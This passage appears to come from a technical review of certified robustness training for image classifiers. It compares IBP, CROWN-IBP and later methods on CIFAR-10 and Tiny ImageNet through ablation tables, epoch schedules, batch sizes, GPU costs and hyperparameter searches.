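| | ResNeXt | 15.36 ± 0.94 | 15.24 ± 0.78 | 13.43 ± 0.17 |
| CIFAR-10, 70 | CNN-7 | 69.88 ± 0.10 | 71.29 ± 0.19 | 68.81 ± 0.24 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 69.77 ± 0.32 | 71.82 ± 0.30 | 68.71 ± 0.29 |
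| | ResNeXt | 71.19 ± 0.21 | 72.50 ± 0.20 | 70.62 ± 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, 160 | CNN-7 | 67.01 ± 0.29 | 69.67 ± 0.38 | 65.58 ± 0.32 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 67.45 ± 0.21 | 70.07 ± 0.42 | 65.91 ± 0.14 |
| | ResNeXt | 68.28 ± 0.15 | 71.26 ± 0.11 | 66.91 ± 0.40 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 80 | CNN-7 | 82.84 | 83.35 | 82.36 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 83.17 | 83.08 | 82.75 |
| | ResNeXt | 87.10 | 86.43 | 85.78 |

The full method has the lowest error in every row. On CIFAR-10 with 160 epochs, it beat plain IBP by about 1.4 points on all three networks, so the gain isn't specific to CNN-7. On Tiny ImageNet, the gain was only about half a point for CNN-7 and the Wide-ResNet.

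On CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP did worse than plain IBP on every network and with both schedules. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' observation that CROWN-IBP tends to need more epochs when it uses loss fusion.

### Against the long schedules

For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Shi and colleagues list these results from other work beside their own:

| Training | Epochs | Standard error | Verified error |
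|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, IBP with an adversarial loss | 3,200 | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-IBP | 3,200 | 54.02% | 66.94% |
| Xu and colleagues, CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 53.71% | 66.62% |
| Balunović and Vechev | 800 | 48.3% | 72.5% |
| Lyu and colleagues, CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 51.94% | 65.08% |
| Bohang Zhang and colleagues, distance network | 800 | 48.32% | 64.90% |
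| Plain IBP, full batch normalization | 160 | 53.80% | 67.01% |
| Full method, mean of five runs | 160 | 51.72% | 65.58% |
| Full method, best run | 160 | 51.06% | 65.03% |

Shi and colleagues quote their best run, 65.03%, in the abstract because earlier papers did not repeat the runs behind their main results, but the mean is a better guide to what one run will produce. The mean is a point below Xu and colleagues' figure, a gap more than three times the standard deviation between runs. Two results from the same year, the ParamRamp network and the distance network, are about half a point better than the mean, but both took at least five times as many epochs.

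Plain IBP also did well. With full batch normalization, its verified error was 67.01%, close to CROWN-IBP's and 1.4 points below the 3,200-epoch result of Gowal and colleagues. On MNIST, it reached 12.03% in 70 epochs, while CROWN-IBP reached 12.06% in 200.

On Tiny ImageNet, the best earlier result was Xu and colleagues' verified error of 84.14%, after 800 epochs. Plain IBP on the normalized CNN-7 lowered this by 1.3 points in 80 epochs, and the initialization and regularizers lowered it by another 0.5. However, the full method misclassified 74.29% of unperturbed images, compared with 72.18% for Xu and colleagues, so part of the gain may reflect a different balance between accuracy and provable robustness.

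### Epochs and weight updates

The 160-epoch schedule has a twentieth of the epochs that Gowal and colleagues used in 2018, but well over half the weight updates. At 391 steps per epoch, it has 62,560 updates. Their 3,200 epochs had only 100,000 because their batches were more than twelve times as large. The ramp shrank from 50,000 steps to 31,280, so ε rose only about 1.6 times as fast per step, on average, as in 2018.

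Training for fewer epochs still saves computation, because the work in an epoch depends mainly on the number of images. But some of the shorter schedules' success may come from smaller batches. Kaulen and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that larger batches made certified training perform worse. Shi and colleagues didn't vary the batch size in their main comparisons, so those comparisons can't show how much it contributed.

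The 70-epoch schedule is a more severe test. Its ramp lasts 7,820 steps, less than a sixth of the original number.

### The ablation, row by row

To separate the effects of the changes, Shi and colleagues trained CNN-7 on CIFAR-10 in eight configurations, five times each, with both schedules. The last column gives the reduction in verified error from the longer schedule, in percentage points.

| Batch normalization | IBP initialization | Regularizers | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs | Gain from length |
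|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | None | 70.18 ± 0.18% | 69.43 ± 0.28% | 0.75 |
| Convolutional layers | No | None | 71.12 ± 0.42% | 69.21 ± 0.30% | 1.91 |
| All hidden layers | No | None | 69.88 ± 0.10% | 67.01 ± 0.29% | 2.87 |
| All hidden layers | Yes | None | 69.60 ± 0.35% | 67.63 ± 0.34% | 1.97 |
| All hidden layers | Yes | Tightness | 68.96 ± 0.49% | 66.74 ± 0.20% | 2.22 |
| All hidden layers | Yes | Balance | 69.38 ± 0.23% | 66.46 ± 0.44% | 2.92 |
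| All hidden layers | No | Both | 69.29 ± 0.28% | 66.34 ± 0.38% | 2.95 |
| All hidden layers | Yes | Both | 68.81 ± 0.24% | 65.58 ± 0.32% | 3.23 |

If single runs vary by about 0.3 points, the difference between two five-run means varies by about 0.2 points by chance alone. Differences below roughly 0.4 points are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

The first row is plain IBP with PyTorch's default weights and no batch normalization, the combination in which interval bounds explode. It still trained without trouble on both schedules, including the one with the 20-epoch ramp. A network that ignored its input would have a verified error of 90%, and the spread on each schedule is too small for any of the five runs to have ended there. Shi and colleagues warn that certified training can easily diverge without a long warm-up, but their plainest configuration did not diverge. Their ramp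 starts gently, which may have helped.

At 160 epochs, this configuration came within a percentage point of Gowal and colleagues' result, which had the benefit of an adversarial loss, and beat the 70.81% that Zhang and colleagues got from IBP in 3,200 epochs. The networks differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of schedule length, but it does show that plain IBP doesn't need thousands of epochs to reach about 70%.

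Normalizing only the convolutional layers, as Xu and colleagues had done, made no clear difference at 160 epochs and raised the error by almost a point at 70. Also normalizing the one hidden fully connected layer, where the intervals widen most, lowered the error by 2.2 points at 160 epochs, the largest reduction from any single step in the table.

When Shi and colleagues added IBP initialization alone, the error rose from 67.01% to 67.63%. That increase is about three times what chance would typically produce, so the initialization probably hurt slightly on the longer schedule. At 70 epochs, it lowered the error by 0.3 points, which could be chance.

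Shi and colleagues suggest that the long warm-up in the old schedules can be seen as an inefficient way of finding better starting weights for training at the full radius. If those weights only had to produce narrow intervals, IBP initialization alone should have replaced much of the warm-up. It didn't, which fits Mao, Müller and colleagues' finding that the initialization narrows intervals without making them tighter relative to the true range.

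In the normalized network at 160 epochs, IBP initialization lowered the error by 0.8 points with both regularizers but raised it by 0.6 points without them. With IBP initialization, the tightness term alone lowered the error by 0.9 points, the balance term alone by 1.2 and both together by 2.05, so their effects were roughly additive. With the default initialization, the two terms together lowered it by only 0.7 points.

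At 70 epochs, this dependence nearly disappears. The initialization added 0.3 points without the regularizers and 0.5 with them, and most of the regularizers' benefit came from the tightness term. That may be because a fast ramp leaves less time to tighten the bounds, though the differences are small.

### Which change mattered most

Together, the changes lowered the verified error by 3.85 points at 160 epochs. Full batch normalization accounts for 2.4 points and the initialization and regularizers for the other 1.4. This split depends on the order of the changes. Normalization lowers the error by 4.3 points if it comes last, because the other changes don't help without it. In either order, it is the most important change on the longer schedule.

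On the 70-epoch schedule, the total gain was 1.4 points, of which normalization contributed 0.3 and the initialization and regularizers 1.1. The changes designed for the warm-up thus mattered more than normalization when the warm-up was very short, but they didn't make up for the shorter training. The full method had a verified error of 68.81% after 70 epochs, while plain IBP on the same normalized network reached 67.01% after 160.

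Later researchers have widely adopted normalization. Kaulen and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues with showing that it generally benefits certified training, and Melis and colleagues use CNN-7 with batch normalization after every layer except the last. Mao and colleagues include normalization in *CTBENCH*. They also apply IBP initialization to every certified method there, although the initialization alone had not helped CNN-7 at 160 epochs.

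### Length still mattered

Shi and colleagues' full method gained more from extra epochs than plain IBP did. Going from 70 to 160 epochs lowered the error by 3.2 points for the full method, compared with 0.75 points for plain IBP without normalization. This suggests that their changes did not remove the need for long training, and there is no sign that the full method had stopped improving at 160 epochs.

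The longer CIFAR-10 schedule extends the ramp from 20 to 80 epochs and the full-radius phase from 49 to 79, so the gain may have come from either. Tiny ImageNet offers a cleaner test because its ramp doubled from 10 to 20 epochs while the total stayed at 80. For both plain IBP and the full method, on all three networks, verified error changed by less than 0.3 points and standard error fell by 0.2 to 1.3 points. Lengthening the ramp by shortening the full-radius phase therefore made the networks slightly more accurate, with about the same guarantee. CIFAR-10 could behave differently because its target radius is eight times as large.

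### The distance network on a short schedule

Bohang Zhang and colleagues trained the networks in *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) for 800 epochs, even though these networks have no exploding intervals. When Shi and colleagues shortened every phase of that schedule proportionally, to 160 epochs in total, the verified error rose from 64.90% to 68.44%.

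The reason for this dependence on length lies in the distance neuron itself. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) describes its operation as highly non-smooth. Only the input with the largest difference from its stored value affects the output, so the other inputs get no gradient. To get around this, Bohang Zhang and colleagues replaced the largest difference during training with

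(Σⱼ |xⱼ − wⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

where x holds the inputs and w the stored values. As p grows, this approaches the largest difference. Suppose a neuron has two inputs that differ from their stored values by 0.3 and 0.4. With p = 2, the output is 0.5, and it changes by 0.6 and 0.8 per unit change in the two differences. With p = 8, the output is 0.405 and the two rates are 0.12 and 0.92. In the limit the output is 0.4, the rates are 0 and 1, and the first input no longer has any influence.

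Training therefore needs a schedule for p as well as for ε, and shortening the run makes both rise faster. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes, but it shows that a network can depend on a long schedule for reasons unrelated to loose interval bounds. It also shows that a network can lose 3.5 points when the schedule is cut fivefold, even if its architecture limits the growth of the intervals.

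### The missing controls

Shi and colleagues present their results as an improvement over earlier ones "under the same network architecture", but they note that their networks have batch normalization after every layer, which the earlier networks lacked. Measuring what the long schedule contributed would require training the same normalized CNN-7 with plain IBP for 160 epochs and for 2,000 or 3,200, with the same batch size. Their experiments don't include the longer runs, so we can't tell whether plain IBP's 67.01% is close to the best this network can do or several points above it.

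The closest substitute is CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, which Xu and colleagues trained for 2,000 epochs and Shi and colleagues for 160. Verified error was 66.62% with the long schedule and 69.67% with the short one, even though the short runs used the better-normalized network. For this method, at least, the extra epochs seem to have lowered verified error by three points or more.

Shi and colleagues also did not train their full method on a long schedule. Its gain of 3.2 points between 70 and 160 epochs suggests it would improve further with more, but two schedule lengths are too few to tell where the improvement would level off. A third useful control would keep the full-radius phase at 79 epochs on CIFAR-10 and change only the ramp. That would directly test whether the slow rise of ε caused the better results or the networks needed more training at the target radius.

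## How much of the computing cost came from the schedule

The computing time for a training run is the number of epochs multiplied by the average time per epoch. A longer schedule adds epochs, while computing bounds makes each epoch take longer, so we can separate the two effects by timing single epochs.

### The cost of one epoch

Shi and colleagues timed single epochs on one NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. The table gives their times in seconds. The last two columns apply only during the ramp, because every method uses IBP alone at the full radius.

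| Dataset | Network | Ordinary | IBP | IBP with regularizers | CROWN-IBP with loss fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CNN-7 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 64.0 | 78.5 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 43.7 | 114.7 | 134.7 | 170.7 |
| | ResNeXt | 38.7 | 102.7 | 129.6 | 183.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | CNN-7 | 282.2 | 431.4 | 500.4 | 663.8 |
| | Wide-ResNet | 270.2 | 399.8 | 464.6 | 592.1 |
| | ResNeXt | 197.2 | 430.5 | 626.3 | 883.1 |

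On CIFAR-10, an IBP epoch of CNN-7 takes 1.8 times as long as an ordinary one. Across the six rows, the ratio ranges from 1.5 to 2.7. IBP needs two matrix multiplications per affine layer instead of one, and batch normalization adds a third multiplication for the unperturbed images. Work that doesn't depend on the bounds, such as loading the images, probably keeps the ratio below three.

During the ramp, the regularizers add 17% to the time of an IBP epoch for CNN-7 on CIFAR-10, and the linear bounds of CROWN-IBP add 43%. The whole 160-epoch schedule takes 8,748 seconds (2.4 hours) with plain IBP, 9,512 seconds (2.6 hours) with the full method and 10,641 seconds (3.0 hours) with CROWN-IBP. Shi and colleagues estimated these totals by multiplying each epoch time by the number of epochs in its phase.

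The full method's extra 764 seconds are enough for 14 more epochs of plain IBP. Between 70 and 160 epochs, plain IBP's verified error fell by about 0.03 percentage points per epoch, so 14 more epochs would probably lower it by less than half a point. The initialization and regularizers lowered it by 1.4 points, so they were the better use of the time.

### The long runs against the short one

The original 3,200-epoch run used TPUs, so its running time is little help in estimating how long training takes on a graphics card. Zhang and colleagues later timed IBP and CROWN-IBP on four RTX 2080 Ti cards, using a batch size of 128 and a network modelled on Gowal and colleagues' large one. IBP took 11.2 hours (40,496 seconds), and CROWN-IBP without loss fusion took 25.4 hours (91,288 seconds).

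Shi and colleagues list both as 3,200-epoch runs and multiply the times by four to account for the four cards. They do the same for Xu and colleagues' 2,000-epoch run, which used loss fusion and took 52,362 seconds. For ParamRamp, the activation function with a ceiling, they increase Zhang and colleagues' timings by the overhead that Lyu and colleagues reported, 9% with IBP and 51% with CROWN-IBP.

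The next table compares these runs with the full method's 160-epoch run on CNN-7. The last four columns are calculated from the published times. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour.

| Long run | Epochs | GPU-hours | Total cost, relative to short run | Epochs, relative to short run | Cost per epoch, relative to short run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 3,200 | 45.0 | 17.0 | 20 | 0.85 |
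| IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 49.0 | 18.6 | 20 | 0.93 |
| CROWN-IBP, no loss fusion | 3,200 | 101.4 | 38.4 | 20 | 1.92 |
| CROWN-IBP with ParamRamp | 3,200 | 153.2 | 58.0 | 20 | 2.90 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 2,000 | 58.2 | 22.0 | 12.5 | 1.76 |

For IBP, the whole difference in computation came from the schedule. The long run had 20 times as many epochs, and each took slightly less computation than an epoch of the short run, partly because the long run had no regularizers. If the short run uses plain IBP instead of the full method, the ratio of the long run's total computation to the short run's rises from 17.0 to 18.5.

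For CROWN-IBP without loss fusion, the slower bounds multiply GPU time by almost two, and the number of epochs multiplies it by 20. The two factors also reinforce each other, because CROWN-IBP needs its linear bounds only during the ramp. If the ramp took 1,600 of the 3,200 epochs, the linear bounds added about 127 GPU-seconds to each ramp epoch, making it about 3.5 times as long as an IBP epoch. Lengthening the ramp therefore added much more GPU time than lengthening the full-radius phase by the same number of epochs.

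In theory, according to Zhang and colleagues, linear bounds can take up to about nine times as much computation as IBP when there are ten classes, because nine of the classes are wrong. On the dozen networks they timed, a full run of CROWN-IBP took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as one of IBP, partly because CROWN-IBP makes better use of the graphics card.

The last row of the table overstates how much computing time the bounds take. At the epoch times that Shi and colleagues measured, 900 ramp epochs and 1,100 full-radius epochs of CROWN-IBP with loss fusion would take about 131,000 seconds on one card. That is 14 times the computing time of the short run, not 22 times. More than a third of the long run's computing time must therefore come from something else, such as a different network or inefficiency in running on four cards.

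The same uncertainty affects the other rows. The networks differ slightly, and four cards rarely work four times as fast as one, because they have to exchange results after every step. The times from Zhang and colleagues also look odd. Their IBP run on MNIST took 3,769 seconds on four cards. If it followed their 200-epoch schedule, an epoch took 75 GPU-seconds, compared with 51 on CIFAR-10, although MNIST images are smaller and have only one colour channel. The GPU time per epoch is therefore only a rough figure. But even if the total for the long IBP run were double the true figure, that run would still have used more than eight times as much GPU time as the short one.

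### If the bounds had been free

Another way to compare the two factors is to suppose that computing bounds took no time. An IBP epoch would then take as long as an ordinary epoch, which is 30.0 seconds for CNN-7. The figures below are calculated from Shi and colleagues' epoch times, with 160 nominal epochs in the long schedule and one in the short schedule.

| Schedule | Bounds free | Bounds at IBP's actual cost |
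|---|---|---|
| 160 epochs | 4,800 s | 8,748 s |
| 3,200 epochs | 96,000 s | about 171,000 s |

The bottom right figure is within 6% of the 162,000 GPU-seconds calculated from Zhang and colleagues' timing, so the two sources agree well for plain IBP.

If calculating the bounds had taken no compute, the 3,200-epoch run would have used 44% less compute. Shortening the schedule to 160 epochs cut compute by 95%. Even without the compute for bounds, the 3,200-epoch run would have used ten times as much as the full method's 160-epoch run, including that run's bounds and regularizers. The factor is about seven for the Wide-ResNet and the ResNeXt, whose bounds take more compute relative to ordinary training.

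The result is similar on Tiny ImageNet, where the best earlier run lasted 800 epochs. On CNN-7, 800 ordinary epochs would take 6.4 times as long as the full method's 80-epoch run.

These comparisons measure a real saving only if the short run produces an equally good network. It did on CIFAR-10, but the networks also differed, so the timings can't show how many of the older networks' training epochs were unnecessary.

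Once researchers were using IBP, computing bounds faster could speed up CNN-7's training by a factor of 1.8 at most. Any further speedup had to come from training for fewer epochs.

### Epochs, images and updates

Epoch counts hide large differences in the number of weight updates, as these five CIFAR-10 runs at ε = 8/255 show.

| Run | Batch size | Epochs | Images processed | Weight updates | Verified error |
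|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, long run | 1,600 | 3,200 | 160 million | 100,000 | 67.96% |
| Gowal and colleagues, shorter run | 50 | 350 | 17.5 million | 350,000 | 71.70% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-IBP on TPUs | 1,024 | 3,200 | 160 million | 156,000 | 66.94% |
| Zhang and colleagues, CROWN-IBP on four GPUs | 128 | 3,200 | 160 million | 1.25 million | 67.11% |
| Shi and colleagues, full method | 128 | 160 | 8 million | 62,560 | 65.58% |

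The 20-fold cut in epochs was only a 1.6-fold cut in updates. The original epoch count was so high partly because large batches suited the hardware. If the 32 TPU cores shared each batch of 1,600 equally, each core processed 50 images per step. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to 5 million images per core, or 100 passes through CIFAR-10. The other 31 cores processed the remaining 3,100 epochs in parallel.

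Gowal and colleagues also report a shorter CIFAR-10 run with a batch size of 50, which equals one core's share of the large batch. Its verified error after 350 epochs was 71.70%. The long run's error was 3.7 percentage points lower when verified with the exact solver and 3.3 points lower when verified with IBP. At the epoch time measured for CNN-7, 350 epochs of IBP take about 5.3 hours on one card and 3,200 epochs take about 48 hours, although batches of 50 would probably use the card less efficiently. Almost nine tenths of the long run's computation therefore went into reducing verified error by the last three or four points.

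More weight updates can't explain this gain, because the shorter run made 3.5 times as many. The long run processed nine times as many images in total and averaged each update over 32 times as many, which reduces the random error in its direction by a factor of about 5.7. Since the total number of images and the number per update both changed, we can't tell from this comparison which of them helped. The adversarial loss used in the long run may also account for some of the difference, if the shorter run didn't use it.

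The larger batches may have saved time. Updates have to happen one after another, but the cores can process the images in a batch in parallel. With 50 images per core in both cases, the 350,000 updates of the 350-epoch run would take about 3.5 times as long as the 100,000 updates of the 3,200-epoch run, ignoring communication between cores. The 3,200-epoch run could therefore have finished well before the 350-epoch run, even though it used nine times as much computation.

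On SVHN, the long schedule helped much less. Gowal and colleagues report that 240 epochs with batches of 50 came within 1% of the verified error reached after 2,200 epochs. The shorter run processed about a ninth as many images but made about 352,000 updates, nearly the same number as the shorter CIFAR-10 run. SVHN's perturbation radius was 0.01, about two and a half brightness steps, compared with eight on CIFAR-10. A small target radius may need less training, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

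The two CROWN-IBP runs by Zhang and colleagues come closest to a test of batch size alone. They repeated their best TPU runs with smaller batches on four graphics cards to show that TPUs weren't necessary. If the repeat also lasted 3,200 epochs, as the listing by Shi and colleagues implies, the smaller batches meant eight times as many updates. Its verified error was nevertheless 0.17 points higher, although at ε = 2/255 it was half a point lower (45.50% compared with 46.03%).

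Eight times as many updates made almost no difference when the number of epochs stayed the same. The number of images processed may matter more than the number of updates. Or both runs may have been so long that more images or updates would not have helped, in which case some of the 3,200 epochs were unnecessary. The good results after 160 epochs favour the second explanation, but they come from a different network trained with a different method.

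How much time the shorter schedule saves depends on the hardware. On a single graphics card, computing time is roughly proportional to the number of images processed, so the shorter schedule reduces it by a factor of close to 20. With enough processors to run each large batch in parallel, the time depends mainly on the number of consecutive updates, and the reduction could be as small as a factor of 1.6.

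### When the bounds cost more than the schedule

The schedule dominates the cost only because IBP's bounds are cheap. Gowal and colleagues timed four kinds of training with their small MNIST network on another graphics card, a Titan Xp:

| Training | Time per epoch | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5 s | 1 |
| IBP | 3.5 s | 2.3 |
| Adversarial, seven attack steps | 8.5 s | 5.7 |
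| Linear bounds of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues | 2 min | 80 |

IBP took less than half as much computing time as adversarial training. An epoch with the linear bounds of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues took as long as 34 epochs of IBP, even though their method saved time by estimating part of the calculation from 50 random projections. For 100 epochs, ordinary training would take two and a half minutes, IBP about six minutes and the linear bounds over three hours. If computing the bounds took no time, the linear-bounds run would be 80 times shorter, a larger saving than the 20-fold cut in epochs on CIFAR-10.

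These linear bounds take so much computation because, as in full CROWN, every hidden unit needs its own backward pass. Zhang and colleagues compare how the computation grows for a network of L layers with n units each. An ordinary pass takes work proportional to Ln². Full linear bounds multiply this by roughly Ln, the total number of units, while CROWN-IBP multiplies it by roughly the number of classes. With four layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, the multipliers are about 4,000 for full linear bounds, 10 for CROWN-IBP and 2 for IBP.

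With 50 random projections, the measured ratios are smaller but still vary a great deal. Zhang and colleagues timed complete training runs on ten small and medium-sized networks, five for each dataset:

| Dataset | IBP | CROWN-IBP | Linear bounds of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues | Linear bounds relative to IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cheapest network | 245 s | 371 s | 1,708 s | 7 |
| MNIST, most expensive network | 1,032 s | 3,649 s | 160,794 s | 156 |
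| CIFAR-10, cheapest network for the linear bounds | 734 s | 1,148 s | 2,372 s | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, most expensive network | 1,407 s | 4,137 s | 51,145 s | 36 |

The most compute-intensive MNIST run took 44.7 hours with linear bounds and 17 minutes with IBP. The 3,200-epoch IBP run on CIFAR-10 used about as much compute as the linear-bound run, at 45.0 GPU-hours. Nearly all of the linear-bound run's time went into computing bounds, while most of the CIFAR-10 run's time came from the number of epochs.

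Memory was also a limit. On a small four-layer MNIST network, the linear bounds needed four times as much memory as CROWN-IBP, and training with them took eight times as long. Gowal and colleagues could not use the method on any network larger than their medium-sized one.

With bounds this slow to compute, a schedule of thousands of epochs would have been impractical. For the slowest CIFAR-10 network in the table, they take 36 times as long as IBP. At that rate, 3,200 epochs would take about 1,600 GPU-hours, or 68 days on a single GPU.

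## Schedule length as a tuning choice in later methods

When a CIFAR-10 run takes a few hours on one graphics card, researchers can repeat it with different settings, and the ramp length becomes one of about a dozen numbers to choose. Newer methods such as SABR and MTL-IBP each add a setting for how much influence the interval bounds have. The attacks they combine with IBP also add several steps to each weight update. Kaulen and colleagues report that all state-of-the-art methods still use the regularizers of Shi and colleagues, and that recent work has also kept Shi and colleagues' initialization.

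### Epoch totals since 2021

Epoch totals have risen again, though they are still far below 2,000. De Palma and colleagues, who introduced MTL-IBP in 2024, trained on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs at ε = 2/255 and for 260 at ε = 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet they used 160 epochs, twice as many as Shi and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues adopted the same totals in 2026 for all the methods they compared. The last column of the table is calculated from the batch sizes.

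| Training | Dataset | Epochs | Batch size | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, 2021 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 160 | 128 | 63,000 |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 260 | 128 | 102,000 |
| Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 260 | 512 | 25,000 |
| Shi and colleagues, 2021 | Tiny ImageNet | 80 | 128 | 63,000 |
| MTL-IBP, 2024 | Tiny ImageNet | 160 | 128 | 125,000 |
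| Kaulen and colleagues, 2026 | Tiny ImageNet | 160 | 512 | 31,000 |

Training with MTL-IBP for 260 epochs takes about as many weight updates as Gowal and colleagues made in 3,200 epochs. Kaulen and colleagues make only a quarter as many updates as MTL-IBP because they chose large batches to make full use of modern graphics cards. They did so even though they had found that larger batches hurt certified training. They give no reason for their epoch totals except that they followed the earlier work, and they didn't try other totals.

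### The price of choosing a schedule

The settings of a schedule depend on one another, so tuning them one at a time can miss good combinations. A longer ramp leaves less time at the full radius unless the total number of epochs also increases. It also delays the learning rate cuts, which normally come after the ramp. The regularizers act only during the ramp, so lengthening it applies them for more epochs and may change their best weight.

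The time needed to try every combination grows quickly. Three values each for the nominal phase, the ramp, the regularizer weight and the epochs of two learning rate cuts give 243 combinations. At 2.4 hours each, the time for 160 epochs of plain IBP on an RTX 2080 Ti, they would take more than 24 days on one card. *CTBENCH* used this kind of grid search, with up to 250 training runs.

Kaulen and colleagues replaced the grid with Bayesian optimization. The search first trains ten networks with random settings and measures their standard and verified errors. It then fits a statistical model that predicts both errors from the settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It uses the model to pick the settings with the largest expected improvement, trains a network with them, adds the result to the data, and repeats until it has trained 100 networks. Kaulen and colleagues ran each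 search three times with different random seeds, so every method got 300 training runs per benchmark.

The result is a Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network in the search beats on one error without doing worse on the other. Earlier researchers had mostly reported a single network per method. Developers partly choose how to balance the two errors, so one method could look better than another just because it was tuned for a different balance.

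In the search, the nominal phase could last from zero to five epochs, and the ramp from ten epochs to three quarters of the total. The regularizer weight could lie between 0 and 1, and the training radius could be up to twice the test radius. The first learning rate cut was timed from the end of the ramp, and the second from the first cut. A cut scheduled after the last epoch did not take place.

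At ε = 8/255, 300 runs of 260 epochs come to 78,000 epochs, or 24 times the longest schedule of 2018. These runs took 159 hours for plain IBP on an NVIDIA H100, a much faster card than the RTX 2080 Ti. The table shows the hours for all four methods.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 96 | 159 | 758 |
| CROWN-IBP | 318 | 457 | 1,568 |
| SABR | 227 | 297 | 1,495 |
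| MTL-IBP | 237 | 340 | 1,577 |

The short schedules made it possible to train hundreds of networks for each comparison, so they didn't reduce the total computation in this kind of research. The search also varied the optimizer, the learning rate and the loss weights, so only part of its computation comes from choosing a schedule. Reusing published settings avoids nearly all of the search computation.

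During the search, Kaulen and colleagues used only bounds that are quick to compute. Afterwards they checked selected networks with a complete verifier, a solver that keeps splitting the problem until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or until 1,000 seconds have passed. For the 13 IBP networks at 8/255, this added 494 hours, three times as long as the search. The resulting ranking was the same as the one from the quick bounds. At 2/255 the two rankings often differed, most of all for MTL-IBP.

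Cutting the time limit to 100 seconds preserved most of the CIFAR-10 fronts and greatly reduced the verification time. Stopping the search early was riskier because, although 50 runs per seed usually gave a good approximation, some fronts still improved noticeably after 75 runs.

### The ramps that the search chose

Kaulen and colleagues list the settings of up to three networks from each front: the one with the lowest standard error, the one with the lowest verified error and one from the middle. The table shows the range of these networks' ramp lengths in epochs.

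| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 (160 epochs) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (260 epochs) | Tiny ImageNet (160 epochs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67–89 | 129–163 | 51–80 |
| CROWN-IBP | 54–74 | 111–162 | 59–65 |
| SABR | 104–108 | 102–147 | 25–44 |
| MTL-IBP | 74–83 | 111–160 | 86–87 |

None of these networks used a ramp near the ten-epoch minimum. For plain IBP on CIFAR-10, the ramp took between 42% and 63% of the epochs, close to the half that Gowal and colleagues and Shi and colleagues had each chosen by hand. SABR on Tiny ImageNet was the exception, with a shorter ramp of 25 to 44 epochs. At this radius, the search reduced the width of SABR's propagated box to at most 0.2% of the full width. SABR's intervals were therefore narrow from the start, which may be why it needed less time to adapt.

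Kaulen and colleagues also estimated how much each setting contributed to the variation in the results. For plain IBP, the weight κ on the ordinary loss was among the most important settings, and the best networks combined high values of κ with longer nominal phases and ramps than earlier work had used. For SABR, longer ramps helped on CIFAR-10 and shorter ones on Tiny ImageNet. However, the search changed every setting at once, so these findings provide weaker evidence than an experiment that changed only the ramp would. For example, a long ramp might look useful because the search happened to combine it with a good learning rate.

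The next table shows the networks with the lowest verified error among those listed at 8/255. The learning rate cuts are converted to epochs from the start of training.

| Method | Phases | Learning rate cuts | Regularizer weight | Standard error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 4+111+145 | 214 | 0.37 | 48.13% | 64.26% |
| IBP | 4+163+93 | 215, 233 | 0.43 | 49.02% | 64.65% |
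| SABR | 5+147+108 | 246 | 0.77 | 45.07% | 65.04% |
| CROWN-IBP | 0+123+137 | 170, 214 | 0.22 | 50.27% | 65.22% |

Several different schedules evidently work about equally well at this radius. The verified errors differ by less than a percentage point, although the ramps range from 111 to 163 epochs and the regularizer weight varies more than threefold. The MTL-IBP and SABR networks had only one learning rate cut, because the second would have come after epoch 260.

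The IBP network's final training radius was 11.7/255, or 1.47 times the test radius. Its ramp took twice as many epochs as that of Shi and colleagues, but only about 16,000 weight updates to their 31,000 because the batches were larger. On average, ε rose by 1/255 every 1,360 updates, compared with every 5,700 in the 2018 run.

The search also brought back part of the 2018 recipe, the gradual change from the ordinary loss to the worst-case loss. Shi and colleagues and *CTBENCH* had set κ to zero throughout, so training used only the worst-case loss. For the IBP network in the table, κ starts at 0.71 and appears to end at about 0.46, close to the final value of 1/2 that Gowal and colleagues sometimes used. (The published table lists 0.641 as the end value, but some of its end values exceed the starting values, which the search did not allow, so the listed end values are probably factors by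 which the starting values are multiplied.) Kaulen and colleagues conclude that researchers should not have abandoned the gradual change.

### Plain IBP at 8/255, five years on

Retuning has barely changed the verified error of IBP on CNN-7, but it has lowered the standard error. All rows below use the initialization and regularizers of Shi and colleagues.

| IBP training | Verification | Standard error | Verified error |
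|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, best run | interval bounds | 51.06% | 65.03% |
| *CTBENCH* | complete verifier | 51.49% | 64.72% |
| Kaulen and colleagues, lower verified error | complete verifier | 49.02% | 64.65% |
| Kaulen and colleagues, lower standard error | complete verifier | 47.41% | 64.91% |

Between 2021 and 2026, the lowest verified error fell by 0.38 percentage points, and the stronger verifier may account for some of that. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as insignificant, because results varied by about that much when they repeated training with new random seeds. Standard error fell by up to 3.7 points at about the same verified error, which is well outside that range.

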